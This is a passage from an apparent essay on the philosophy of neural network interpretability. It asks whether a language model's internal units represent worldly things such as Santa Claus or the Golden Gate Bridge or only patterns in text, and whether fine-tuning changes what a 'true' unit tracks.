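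Geiger and colleagues therefore also ask whether a causal model predicts what the network will do on new kinds of input. If a unit stands for "the second pair matches" in general, it should have the same role when the shapes are replaced by arrows pointing up or down. They cite work on models that judge whether a price lies between two others. Variables found with linear methods helped predict whether a model would also answer correctly for prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Researchers could similarly find the horse unit's role using daylight photographs, then test it on night photographs, drawings and unfamiliar breeds.

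### Santa Claus and talk of Santa Claus

The units of a language model trained only on text might stand for things in the world or only for the ways people write about them. The question is especially difficult for a Santa Claus unit, because there is no Santa for it to carry information about. The unit can still help the model predict that "reindeer" or "chimney" will come next.

Selection explains fairly naturally what a Santa unit stands for. Training kept the unit because it helped predict text, and a shared story explains the regularities in that text, so the unit could stand for a character in that story. The regularities in writing about the Golden Gate Bridge depend partly on a real bridge that writers have seen, so a unit that tracks them might stand for the bridge itself. But it might equally stand for writing about the bridge, just as the dog state might stand for an image on the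 retina.

The prediction account allows mistakes even about Santa. A model whose unit led it to expect a Santa who wears green would make poor predictions about most Christmas stories. But if the model predicts only text, only text can show that its predictions are wrong. The causal-model account doesn't settle whether a unit represents things in the world or only text, because it takes the meanings of the inputs and outputs for granted. A unit between them can inherit reference to bridges if the word "bridge" already refers to bridges, but if the inputs are only strings of characters, the unit may represent only patterns in them.

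Further training may change this. Harding cites a proposal by Mollo and Millière that tuning language models after their initial training gives them tasks that involve the world. A model that people reward for correct answers does better if it tracks the facts, even where popular writing is wrong.

A unit labelled "true" might instead track what people often write. Researchers could measure its activations, before and after tuning, on common misconceptions, which are false but appear often in text, and on obscure facts, which are true but appear rarely. If the unit fired on the misconceptions before tuning and only on the facts afterwards, that would suggest that tuning had changed what it tracks.
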